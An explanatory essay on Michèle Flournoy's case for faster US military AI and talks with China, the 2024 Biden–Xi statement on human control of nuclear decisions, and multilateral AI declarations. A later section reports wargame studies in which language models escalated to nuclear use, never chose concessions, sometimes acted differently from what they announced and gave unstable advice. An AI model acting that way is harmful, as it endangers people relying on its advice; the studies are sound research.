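# Michèle Flournoy on US–China talks about military AI and human control of nuclear weapons

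## Flournoy's argument for faster military AI and talks with China

Michèle Flournoy is an American defense strategist who ran the Pentagon's policy office under President Barack Obama. She wants the US military to adopt artificial intelligence faster because she fears that China will otherwise overtake it. She also wants Washington to talk with Beijing about AI, as it once talked with Moscow about nuclear arms. Both countries have nuclear weapons and are building AI into their armed forces to analyze intelligence, find targets and steer drones. An error in one of these systems could push a crisis in a direction that neither government chose. The gravest decision in such a crisis would be whether to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a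 retired general and founding director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, takes their agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus.

Nuclear command and control is the authority, procedures and systems through which a leader decides on nuclear use and subordinates carry out the order. The sensors, networks and computers that support it are called NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* puts the American system at more than 200 components and notes that simple forms of AI are already used in areas such as early-warning sensors. So a promise to keep AI out of the launch decision is much narrower than a promise to keep it out of NC3.

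Inadvertent escalation happens when a conflict grows more severe without either side intending it, for instance after an accident or a misread signal. Governments try to reduce that danger with confidence-building measures. These are voluntary steps, such as a hotline or advance notice of a missile test, that make a rival's conduct easier to understand without limiting its weapons. When officials will not talk, or will not talk frankly, experts and former officials from the two countries sometimes meet instead, in what diplomats call Track II dialogue. The participants do not speak for their governments and cannot commit them to anything, but they can keep talking for a long time. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman drew on seven years of one such dialogue about AI and national security.

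### Career and commercial interests

Flournoy was under secretary of defense for policy from February 2009 to February 2012, which made her the defense secretary's principal adviser on national security and defense policy. WestExec Advisors, the strategic advisory firm she co-founded in 2017, says in its biography *Michèle Flournoy* that she led the work on the department's 2012 Strategic Guidance. In 2007 she co-founded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a bipartisan think tank that she later ran and now chairs. In a podcast interview, ChinaTalk's *Michèle Flournoy on The US-China Strategic Calculus*, she recalled writing her Oxford master's thesis on the ethics of nuclear deterrence.

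She also has ties to companies in the market she writes about. In her 2023 essay on military AI, she disclosed that she had advised Shield AI, which makes the drone in the essay's opening scene, and was then advising Rhombus Power, whose software helps US Strategic Command watch for movements of nuclear missiles. She has been on the board of Booz Allen Hamilton, a large government contractor, since 2018, and the company's profile page, *Michèle Flournoy*, lists her as chair of its nominating and governance committee.

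These ties bear more on her argument for faster adoption than on her argument for talks with China. Firms of this kind would benefit from quicker purchases of commercial software and from public money to carry prototypes into production, but no firm would obviously benefit from a forum with Chinese officials. The ties don't refute her case for adoption, since readers can examine her reasons without trusting her, but they are grounds for some caution when she praises a product whose maker she has advised.

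### The 2020 essay on deterring China

AI is only a small part of Flournoy's argument in *How to Prevent a War in Asia* (2020), published in Foreign Affairs in June 2020 and reprinted in full by the magazine Majalla. She starts from the premise that neither government wants a war but that they could stumble into one. Deterrence works only if a potential attacker believes that an attack would fail or bring unacceptable losses, and Flournoy thought that Beijing had begun to doubt both American strength and will.

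On strength, she cited China's investment in missiles, electronic warfare and cyber weapons that could keep US forces from reaching East Asia, or cut their communications once they arrived. On will, she pointed to the financial crisis of 2008–9, which she said gave Beijing a lasting story of American decline. She also cited the promised "pivot" to Asia, which had left troop levels about where they were a decade earlier. Washington had also dropped the Trans-Pacific Partnership trade agreement and left senior diplomatic posts in the region empty.

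If China believed this story, it might blockade or attack Taiwan, assuming that a distracted United States would have to accept the result. Flournoy also describes how a narrower military decision could go wrong. She writes that Chinese plans for an invasion include early cyberattacks on the power grids around important US bases, to keep American forces at home. The same grids supply hospitals and emergency services, so Americans would probably die, which would make their government more determined to fight and bring the United States into the war. This example, which does not involve AI, is the closest her work comes to a full account of inadvertent escalation.

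Her remedy is mostly military. She argues that the United States should be able to defeat an attack or inflict so much harm that Chinese leaders would decide against one. Her example is a credible threat to sink every Chinese military vessel, submarine and merchant ship in the South China Sea within 72 hours. She also wants networks that keep working under attack, fleets of unmanned vehicles and AI that speeds up decisions. She would pay for these partly by reducing purchases of older equipment.

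She turns to diplomacy only in the last paragraph, where she argues that Washington should reopen a "sustained high-level strategic dialogue" with Beijing. She says every administration since Richard Nixon's had followed this practice until Donald Trump's. She wants a regular forum where the two sides can discuss their interests, possible cooperation on matters such as climate change and nonproliferation, and disputes that might otherwise turn violent. She reasons that a deterrent threat prevents war only if the other side understands what will trigger it, so dialogue is part of her military strategy rather than a substitute for it.

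A year later, Flournoy was more specific about what officials might say in talks. In a July 2021 interview, *An Interview with the Honorable Michèle Flournoy* (Miklaucic, 2021), she returned to the attack on the power grid and proposed telling Chinese officials directly that their doctrine would produce the opposite of what they expected. She complained that China had not engaged seriously on confidence-building measures like those Washington and Moscow had worked out. She told ChinaTalk that talks on strategic stability, the conditions that keep nuclear powers from fighting one another, should now also cover conduct in cyberspace and space. She thought it was hard to get China and Russia to discuss these subjects honestly, but "imperative to try".

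### The charge of dominance

Flournoy was a likely candidate for defense secretary in the fall of 2020, and critics read her essay as a preview of Biden's China policy. *The China conundrum*, published in The American Prospect, argues that her talk of reducing the risk of war disguises a program for restoring American primacy. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that argues for military restraint, carried the article's opening on its website. According to the article, Flournoy's idea of deterrence requires the United States to turn back any challenge, in Asia or elsewhere, and no amount of strength will ever be enough because methods of war keep changing. The article also argues that she expects China to comply and never grants that it might have legitimate security interests, beyond presumably defending itself from direct attack.

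Flournoy proposed a forum for both countries to discuss "their respective interests and perspectives", which suggests she wanted more than obedience from China. She also did not ask for unlimited money. She expected the defense budget to stay flat or shrink after the pandemic and told the military services to choose between old programs and new ones.

The 72-hour threat is harder to defend because it covers merchant ships as well as warships, and a force that could carry it out in response to an invasion could also carry it out without one. Flournoy does not consider how Chinese leaders would see that. Chinese commanders who feared such a strike would have a reason to hit American satellites and networks early, which is the doctrine she calls dangerous.

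In the 2020 essay, Flournoy worries only about Chinese miscalculations. When Miklaucic asked her in an interview how the United States might miscalculate, she admitted that Americans "rarely give any thought" to this. Her example was that Washington might mistake a serious Chinese threat for bluster, fail to prevent the action and then have to respond in haste. The concession is real but limited, because the danger still begins with Chinese aggression. She did not raise the possibility that American preparations might frighten China into acting. Critics have described her aim as dominance, and on AI she used the word herself. In the same interview she named three areas of AI in which the United States should "aim to be dominant": resilient military networks, decision support (AI that sorts and interprets information for a human who decides), and the control of many unmanned systems from one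 crewed platform.

Flournoy and her critics disagree less than the rhetoric of 2020 suggests. *War With China Is Preventable, Not Inevitable*, a later article in The Nation by writers from the Quincy Institute, accepts "reasonable measures of deterrence" but rejects an arms race in deterrence's name. Both sides want to prevent a war and accept the need for some military strength, but they disagree about when more of it stops discouraging an attack and starts provoking one.

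### "AI Is Already at War"

By October 2023 some researchers were calling for a pause in AI development, and Flournoy (2023), in *AI Is Already at War*, argued against one on military grounds. She thinks the United States could not stop AI progress because the mathematics is available everywhere, the skills have spread, and people pursue the work out of curiosity and for profit. She also thinks trying to stop it would be a mistake, because if China took the lead, its forces could operate at a pace the United States could not match and do more damage to American networks and infrastructure.

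Both reasons count against a pause by the United States alone. They are weaker against a pause that China also observed and that each side could verify, because the United States would then have much less reason to fear falling behind. The practical objection that nobody could enforce the pause would remain. Flournoy does not discuss a mutual pause, although talks with Beijing would matter most in that case.

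Flournoy argues for adopting military AI because it saves time and could help offset China's advantage in numbers. Software can search thousands of images for a missile launcher in seconds, which frees analysts to judge what the find means and can help commanders act before the enemy responds. Numbers matter most in a war over Taiwan, where the United States would send fewer units over long distances to face massed Chinese forces fighting close to home. Large numbers of cheap drones, in the air and under the sea, could make up part of the difference.

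From this she concludes that the first military to organize itself around data and AI will gain "exponential advances" over its foes. She compares this general rule to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. A good part of her case for urgency depends on the rule being true, but she offers little evidence for it. Several of the uses she reports as already under way are more modest, such as predicting when a ship or a fighter jet needs maintenance, or showing the air force how another squadron of F-35s would affect its bases and personnel. She also credits AI with helping analysts foresee Russia's invasion of Ukraine months ahead, but that doesn't show that AI would give a military a lasting lead.

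Much of the essay concerns obstacles inside the Pentagon. The department has too few people who understand AI. Its purchasing officials learned to buy submarines and jets, whose specifications take years to write, and Congress sets most budgets program by program, so the department cannot shift money to a promising tool. Flournoy proposes a digital corps modeled on the Army Medical Corps, and a service academy that would give technologists a free education in return for at least five years in government. She also wants specialist buyers, whose promotion would depend on how fast they deliver useful technology, and bridge funding for successful prototypes that are not yet in the budget. She raises immigration as well, since fewer than 15 percent of the eligible registrations in the 2023 lottery for skilled-worker visas succeeded.

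She also warns that a model might mistake a person or an object for a target and cause unintended deaths. If users cannot follow a model's reasoning, it might lead planners to make a dangerous decision. She considers this risk greatest when the military uses AI built for one situation in another without enough testing. Even carefully designed systems would be at risk because an enemy could corrupt their data. She gives the example of an adversary who manipulates an image-recognition tool so that it selects a civilian vehicle instead of a military one, causing American forces to harm civilians and lose credibility. Corrupted data could also degrade a weapon or shut it down.

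None of these examples is an AI error that starts or widens a war between the United States and China. When Flournoy described in 2020 and 2021 how such a war might escalate, she gave AI no role in the escalation. Her 2023 essay describes how military AI might fail, but it doesn't discuss what a failure might lead to in a confrontation between nuclear powers, such as a false identification during a standoff near Taiwan. That danger would be the strongest reason for talking to Beijing about AI in particular.

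When Flournoy wrote her 2023 essay, the Pentagon already had rules for AI. It had issued ethical principles in February 2020, it required testing and a way to switch off a system that misbehaves, and, by her account, it had banned AI from nuclear command and control. Flournoy also wants suppliers to reveal where their training data comes from and users to be able to understand how a model behaves. She had already pressed for better testing methods at a webinar on a WestExec report, *Building Trust Through Testing*, according to *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*, from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. In the essay, she argues that carelessness would slow the Pentagon down, because if an AI system contributes to a disaster on the battlefield, soldiers will stop trusting the technology and politicians may suspend it.

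### One sentence on talks with China

American safeguards bind only Americans, so other countries, including competitors, will have to adopt limits too. Flournoy doubts that China accepts the same ethical constraints, especially on fully autonomous weapons. She welcomes a 2021 agreement on the ethics of AI among 193 countries, which includes a principle of human oversight. She writes that the United States "should seek out venues to discuss AI with its potential adversaries ...", as it discussed arms control with the Soviet Union. She also discusses agreement with allies and punishment for countries that break the rules.

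Flournoy gives talks with Beijing only that one sentence in an essay of several thousand words. She does not name a forum, set an agenda or specify whether diplomats, military officers or scientists should do the talking. Talks on AI could cover accidents at sea, autonomous weapons, attacks on data, nuclear launch or all of these, and each topic would need different people and different concessions. She does not mention verification, the means by which one side checks that the other is keeping a promise, or explain why China would want to take part. Her plans for the Pentagon's workforce are more detailed and include how long graduates of the new academy would have to serve.

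Flournoy has returned to the same subjects in later appearances. According to its summary, the November 2023 Foreign Affairs podcast *How Will Artificial Intelligence Transform the Military?* covers her argument that the military has no choice but to move quickly, and the changes the Pentagon needs to do so safely. In *A Conversation with Michele Flournoy*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), she discussed AI in warfare, Taiwan's security and advice for the secretary of defense. She sits on the board of advisors of SCSP, a nonprofit concerned with technological competition.

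On August 5, 2026, she was due to lecture at Dartmouth on whether AI is leading to a more dangerous world. The announcement, Osher at Dartmouth's *Is AI Leading Us Toward a More Dangerous World Disorder?* (2026), asks, without giving answers, how AI will change deterrence, which norms should limit its use, how to persuade other nations to embrace them, and how to train officers so that humans remain accountable for what AI does on the battlefield. Almost three years after the essay, she still listed persuading other countries as an open question.

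### Whether speed undercuts the talks

If Flournoy is right that the first military to adopt AI at scale gains a lead that keeps growing, each side has a reason to hide its capabilities and refuse any limit on them. Each may also suspect that a rival who proposes rules only wants to freeze an advantage. Annett, in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering*, sees something similar in American defense policy, where the emphasis on fast decisions tends to push multinational norms into the background. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, find that the United States and China both remain opaque about AI in their nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which they blame on a competition that puts advantage before stability. These are judgments about incentives rather than measurements, but they describe the conditions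 in which any talks would take place. A Pentagon that followed Flournoy's advice on speed would probably make those conditions worse, and faster decisions would also leave less time to use a hotline.

Confidence-building measures, however, do not limit weapons, so a country can field drones as fast as it likes and still warn a rival when one goes astray. Parts of her program might even help, since better testing would mean fewer accidents to explain. She also wants the Pentagon to be open with the American public about what it "will and will not use AI to do", and Chinese officials would read the same statements. Her colleagues at CNAS (2026) have likewise argued that the United States must adopt AI faster and keep it under human control. This position is common in Washington, and it is consistent as long as the controls do not slow adoption much.

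How much Flournoy's call for faster military AI conflicts with her call for talks with China depends on what the talks would cover, which she did not specify. A limit on drone swarms or decision support would require the United States to hold back in areas where she wants it to dominate. Such a limit would also be hard to verify, since inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can examine software, and her doubts about Chinese restraint make verification more necessary. A rule that only a human may order a nuclear launch would restrict the United States much less, because a military can follow it and still adopt AI nearly everywhere else, including for drones, image analysis and faster conventional decisions.

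## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on nuclear decisions

About a year after Flournoy's essay appeared, the United States and China agreed on a rule of this kind. At their summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Biden and Xi had agreed that their governments would work together on AI safety and risk, and officials held a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. By June, Beijing had reportedly refused to promise that humans would control the use of nuclear weapons. In September, at a summit in Seoul, it declined to endorse a document with similar language. Xi accepted the principle when he met Biden in Lima on November 16, 2024.

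Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. When one asked whether China's position had changed, he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He did not explain further. The Track II dialogue that Hass and Edelman drew on had been going for about five years by then. It probably helped, since experts can try out wording before any ministry has to defend it, but we can't tell from Sullivan's answer how much.

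The United States had achieved little else in its efforts to discuss nuclear risks with China. In its *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a statement of American nuclear policy, the Department of Defense wrote that it had long experience of strategic dialogue and crisis management with Russia but had made little progress with China. This lack of progress helps to explain why the White House gave so much weight to a single sentence.

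### What the two governments published

Each government published its own account of the meeting, and the agreement consists of one sentence in each. The presidents did not sign a joint text. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders affirm "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the Chinese foreign ministry's English version, which appears beside the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, they stress the same need in the same words.

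The American and Chinese accounts differ more in the sentences around the nuclear one. In the American account, the presidents also agree to address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety and develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese account leaves out these commitments and covers only international cooperation and AI for the good of all. Beijing therefore endorsed the nuclear sentence but published no commitment on other military uses of AI, which include nearly everything Flournoy wants the Pentagon to adopt.

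Neither sentence about nuclear weapons mentions AI. The connection comes from the surrounding paragraph and from Sullivan, who presented the statement as one about AI and nuclear doctrine. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) made the contrast between humans and AI explicit.

The statement has no legal force, and Shanahan calls the wider consensus it belongs to nonbinding. The two accounts do not define human control or set up any inspections, exchanges of information or penalties. Verification would be difficult because a government could prove that a person makes the decision only by revealing closely guarded launch procedures. Sullivan classed the statement as nuclear risk reduction, meaning practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation, rather than arms control, which deals with how many weapons countries have and where they deploy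 them. The statement resembles a confidence-building measure, but a weak one because neither side has to show the other anything.

### One warning, from sensor to launch

An example helps show how much the sentence covers. Suppose American and Chinese forces are already fighting near Taiwan, and US satellites detect the heat of several missiles rising from inland China. The missiles carry conventional warheads, but nobody in Washington knows that yet.

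| Step | What people do | What AI might do | Lima wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Operators receive the satellite data | Separate missile launches from fires and noise | Leaves open |
| Warning assessment | Officers judge what the missiles are and where they are heading | Estimate the missile type, the target and the chance of a nuclear warhead | Leaves open |
| Options | Planners prepare responses for the president | Draft and rank responses, and predict China's reaction to each | Leaves open |
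| Leader's decision | The president chooses whether to use nuclear weapons | Nothing that replaces the president's choice | Requires human control |
| Transmission | Staff send the order with proof that it is genuine | Route the message around damaged networks | Leaves open |
| Execution | Crews carry out the order | Run parts of the launch process | Leaves open once a human has decided |

On a plain reading, the statement covers one step out of six. Suppose the software wrongly classifies the warheads as nuclear. Officers pass on its estimate, and a planning tool that uses the estimate without checking it ranks a nuclear response above waiting. The president then decides personally, as the Lima statement requires, but based on false information.

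Shanahan worries about errors that spread in this way. People tend to trust machines too much when they are rushed and under stress, and he adds that leaders may not know that AI has shaped the information they see. One could argue that a president who cannot question the evidence does not really control the decision. The two governments could adopt that broader reading, but nothing they published commits them to it.

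The danger also depends on how much time leaders have. Shanahan notes that a leader who wanted to launch before enemy missiles landed might have only minutes, while other crises could allow days or weeks. In the 2022 review, the Department of Defense said that the United States does not rely on launching under attack, because its forces can survive a first strike, and that the president would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. If so, someone would have a fair chance of catching the mistake about the warheads. A country less sure that its weapons would survive would have less time to look for one.

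### Flournoy's claim of a ban

In her 2023 essay, Flournoy wrote that the Pentagon has "forbidden the use of AI in its nuclear command-and-control systems" and has urged other nuclear powers to do the same. If this were accurate, the United States would already have been doing far more than the Lima statement calls for.

In the 2022 review, the Department of Defense made a different promise, to keep a human "in the loop" wherever an action is critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. This requires a person to take part but does not exclude AI. An officer who checks a computer's missile warning before passing it on is in the loop, even if AI produced the warning.

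The American promise is still much broader than the Lima statement. "Informing" covers the sensors, the warning assessment and the options, at least where they are critical, and "executing" covers the transmission of the order and the launch. Britain and France joined the United States in using similar wording in a 2022 United Nations working paper, which, as Shanahan points out, does not mention AI either. Washington had therefore already publicly committed to human control over most of the chain when China matched it on one step in Lima.

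Flournoy's essay also contains evidence that no ban exists, because the Rhombus Power software it mentions uses AI and serves US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. American doctrine, as Shanahan describes it, divides nuclear command and control into five functions. One of these, situation monitoring, includes collecting and assessing information on forces and possible targets. Software that watches for an enemy's nuclear missiles seems to fall within that function. Flournoy may have meant only that AI cannot order or carry out a launch, which would fit the 2022 review, but her sentence is broader.

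Shanahan's article partly supports her. Writing in September 2025, he found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its NC3 or its formal decision procedures, but he thought it was almost certain to be used in neighboring systems. Strategic Command's leaders have been more enthusiastic about AI. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" and that the technology would stay subordinate to human authority. In October 2024 he had said that AI gives "decision advantage" and helps to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (2025). He also wanted to keep a human decision in the loop.

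His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has continued in the same direction. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he predicts a "profound, possibly existential advantage" for the first nation to harness AI fully and responsibly in areas that include sensing, planning and command and control. Flournoy makes a similar argument about first adopters. Correll also wants to preserve human judgment and reduce the risk of miscalculation. According to Salem's *STRATCOM*, he listed AI integration and NC3 modernization among the Pentagon's current tasks at the command's annual symposium.

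The 2022 review was the Biden administration's policy, and a later administration can replace it. But the commanders' more recent statements fit the same approach, in which AI helps inform nuclear decisions and humans make them. The Lima statement allows this approach, so the United States gave up nothing by agreeing to it. If an American official repeated Flournoy's sentence in talks with China, Chinese officials could challenge it, because they can read Strategic Command's speeches.

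### A language model that imitates Xi

One of Flournoy's own proposals would use AI in a part of the decision chain that the Lima statement does not address. She writes that the United States had many experts on Soviet decision-making during the Cold War, but is still working out how China's leaders turn policy into action. She suggests that US intelligence agencies could train a large language model on all available writings and speeches by Chinese leaders and on American intelligence reports about them. The model would imitate how Xi might decide to carry out stated policy.

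Analysts could ask the model when Xi would be willing to use force against Taiwan, and have it map out how a crisis might unfold and how different decisions would change the result. Flournoy says the model must cite the sources behind its main judgments and must not be prone to "hallucinations", which she describes as inexplicable inferences. It counts as decision support because it would advise analysts and policymakers rather than decide anything.

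A model could meet both conditions and still be wrong about Xi. Governments that want to deter an enemy have reason to sound more willing to fight than they are. Panda and Reddie, two specialists in wargaming, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that public statements on nuclear policy systematically exaggerate the willingness to use nuclear weapons, while the private discussions in which officials express doubts rarely reach a model's training data. A model of Xi built largely from his speeches would have the same problem. Intelligence agencies might be able to correct some of it if they have good reports of what he says in private.

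### The King's College London wargames

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested how language models behave in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modeled loosely on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

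At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step that the game's random accidents raised to the maximum. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions. Payne (2026) writes in a companion article, *Shall we play a game?*, that the models showed little sense of horror at the prospect of all-out nuclear war.

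The rules and instructions explain some of this. The side that escalated further gained territory. Threats of strategic attack counted for much less until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded players for using one. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, backing down would make allies defect. Models that refuse to give ground under such instructions may only be acting on them. But the rules did not make nuclear use inevitable. In the scenario about allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling.

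Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and that newer models might behave differently from these three. Deadlines were also tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Still, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

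The models' predictions matter more for Flournoy's proposal than their use of nuclear weapons. The models often forecast their opponents well, but they could fail badly when an opponent changed its behavior near a deadline. In one final turn, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of bluffing and predicted an all-out conventional effort, while GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes. A model trained on Xi's past words and actions could make the same kind of mistake if he broke with his past in a crisis, which is when Washington would most need a correct forecast. This is only an analogy, since Payne's models were predicting other models and had no intelligence reports.

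The study had no human players, so it could not measure whether a leader would follow a model's advice, question it or ignore it, and it does not show that an AI adviser would lead a president toward nuclear war. Panda and Reddie conclude that such games produce data about language models, not about the human behavior that drives conflict. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

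*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), an experiment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI, comes closer to testing advice. In it, eight models recommended actions to real countries in 151 scenarios. In the 76 scenarios that concerned escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of their answers. Most of these were threats, and no model recommended actual use in more than 1.9 percent of its answers. That figure is a share of single answers, while Payne's 95 percent is a share of whole games with many turns, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, the lower figure suggests that the repeated rounds and the scoring in Payne's games strongly influenced his result.

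Jensen and colleagues also found that the advice was unstable. They put every question to each model five times with the answer choices in random order, and all five replies agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. A planner who asked once would not know whether asking again would produce a different recommendation.

The language a model reasons in can affect its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate, using a prompt that deliberately left out moral considerations. When the strike was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five of the nine models recommended launching in nearly every condition, whatever the language. Touchent did not test Chinese, but American analysts who questioned a model of Xi in English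 would need to know whether it answered differently in Chinese.

These experiments give Flournoy's analysts good reason to run such a model many times, vary the wording and compare its forecasts with those of human experts. The results don't rule out her idea, since a model could still help analysts find a forgotten speech or a possibility they had missed, but they make it risky to show a single forecast of Xi's behavior to a president who has little time to examine it.

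### Whether the statement is cheap

The obvious objection to the Lima statement is that it forbids something neither government was going to do. No leader would willingly give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, and Sullivan conceded that he saw no imminent risk of it. The United States could agree to the statement without changing any of its systems, and there is no public evidence that China had to change any either. Their agreement therefore reveals little about whether either country would accept a limit that required changes.

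Beijing reportedly refused to make this promise only months earlier, which suggests that Chinese officials did not consider it worthless. They may have been saving it as a bargaining chip, or they may have disliked endorsing a principle that Washington was promoting.

Delegation is also more plausible than the objection assumes. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them. A leader who feared being killed in a surprise attack might see the appeal of a system that would retaliate anyway. States can agree on a rule against such systems more easily before any of them wants one.

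Sullivan defended the statement mainly as a precedent. "You need to start somewhere," he told reporters, and he described a long-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything in either field. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, as having promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear use.

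The harder talks would have to cover AI's role in warnings and nuclear options, where a military has more to gain from the technology and more to hide. Shanahan proposes that American leaders require disclosure of any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Washington and Beijing could describe such rules to each other without limiting any weapon or revealing how their software works. This exchange would require more of both governments than the Lima statement did, and it would be the kind of confidence-building measure that Flournoy had complained China would not discuss seriously.

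Biden had two months left in office when he met Xi in Lima. Sullivan told a reporter that he "obviously" had no assurance that Donald Trump's incoming administration would carry out the agreement.

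## The political declaration and other multilateral rules

While the Biden administration was asking China to agree to one sentence on nuclear weapons, it was also asking as many countries as possible to endorse a much longer set of rules, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration covers every military use of AI, from payroll to weapons. The State Department issued the first version on February 16, 2023, at a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and a revised version that November.

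### What endorsing states promise

The November version has ten measures. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reprints them with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped to develop the measures. Under them, states should take steps such as legal reviews to keep their military AI within international law, and senior officials should oversee the systems with the most serious consequences. Each system should have a defined purpose, and the military should test it for that purpose throughout its life. States should also have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

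Another measure is training against automation bias, the habit of approving whatever a machine recommends. An officer with this training would be more likely to question the software in the earlier example, which mistakes conventional warheads for nuclear ones. Steene and Jenks explain that the measures apply to decision support and the handling of intelligence data as well as to weapons. The measures therefore seem to cover missile-warning software, which the Lima statement does not.

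The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors, complaints procedure or penalties. Governments promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, and each decides for itself what is appropriate. They also promise to make their systems auditable, but only by their own defense personnel. A Chinese officer could learn from the declaration how the United States intends to test its drones, but not whether a particular drone passed.

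### The missing nuclear clause

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the twelve measures in the first version. One was that states should keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This was close to the American promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and therefore much broader than the Lima statement. The November text, which AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) reproduces, dropped the measure and does not mention nuclear weapons at all.

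| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control of actions critical to informing and executing a decision on use | Nothing |
| Care by personnel | Appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Appropriate care |
| Exports of military AI | States should discuss how the practices apply | Nothing |
| Automation bias | Nothing specific | Training to reduce it |
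| Civilians | Compliance with the law of war | The same, and states should consider using AI to protect civilians better |

According to CNAS's commentary *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), which Flournoy did not write, no country besides the United States had publicly signed the first version of the declaration, while more than 50 signed the second. The commentary urges Washington to "push for consensus on the nuclear norms" it had removed, which suggests some governments had objected to the nuclear clause. Removing the clause may have won signatures, but the United States changed other wording too, so the later signatures alone don't prove that it did.

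By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed the declaration. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), the State Department hosted delegates from 60 countries that month, and the endorsing states planned three working groups. Countries that had not endorsed the declaration included Brazil, Saudi Arabia and four nuclear-armed states: China, India, Israel and Russia. In The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*, the defense analyst Mark Montgomery complained that the countries whose military AI "should worry us the most" were absent.

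### China's objections and the American retreat

The nuclear clause reappeared in September 2024, at the second REAIM summit in Seoul. More than 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", but China refused, mainly because of its language on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* quotes the Seoul wording as covering "all actions" concerning nuclear use, while the Lima statement, which Xi accepted two months later, covers only "the decision". Beijing may therefore have objected to the breadth of the rule rather than the principle, though it may also have preferred to make the concession directly to an American president.

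Just Security reports that the US-led process behind the declaration stopped when the administration changed in 2025, though it does not mention a formal withdrawal. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the United States told the United Nations that it rejected all attempts at "centralized control and global governance" of AI. It also said it still set the "global gold standard" for responsible military use.

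That December, the General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) records that the United States voted against it, alongside Russia and North Korea, while China neither opposed it nor abstained. A Pentagon memo the next month called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to AI, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Flournoy also wanted fewer barriers, but with stronger testing and safeguards.

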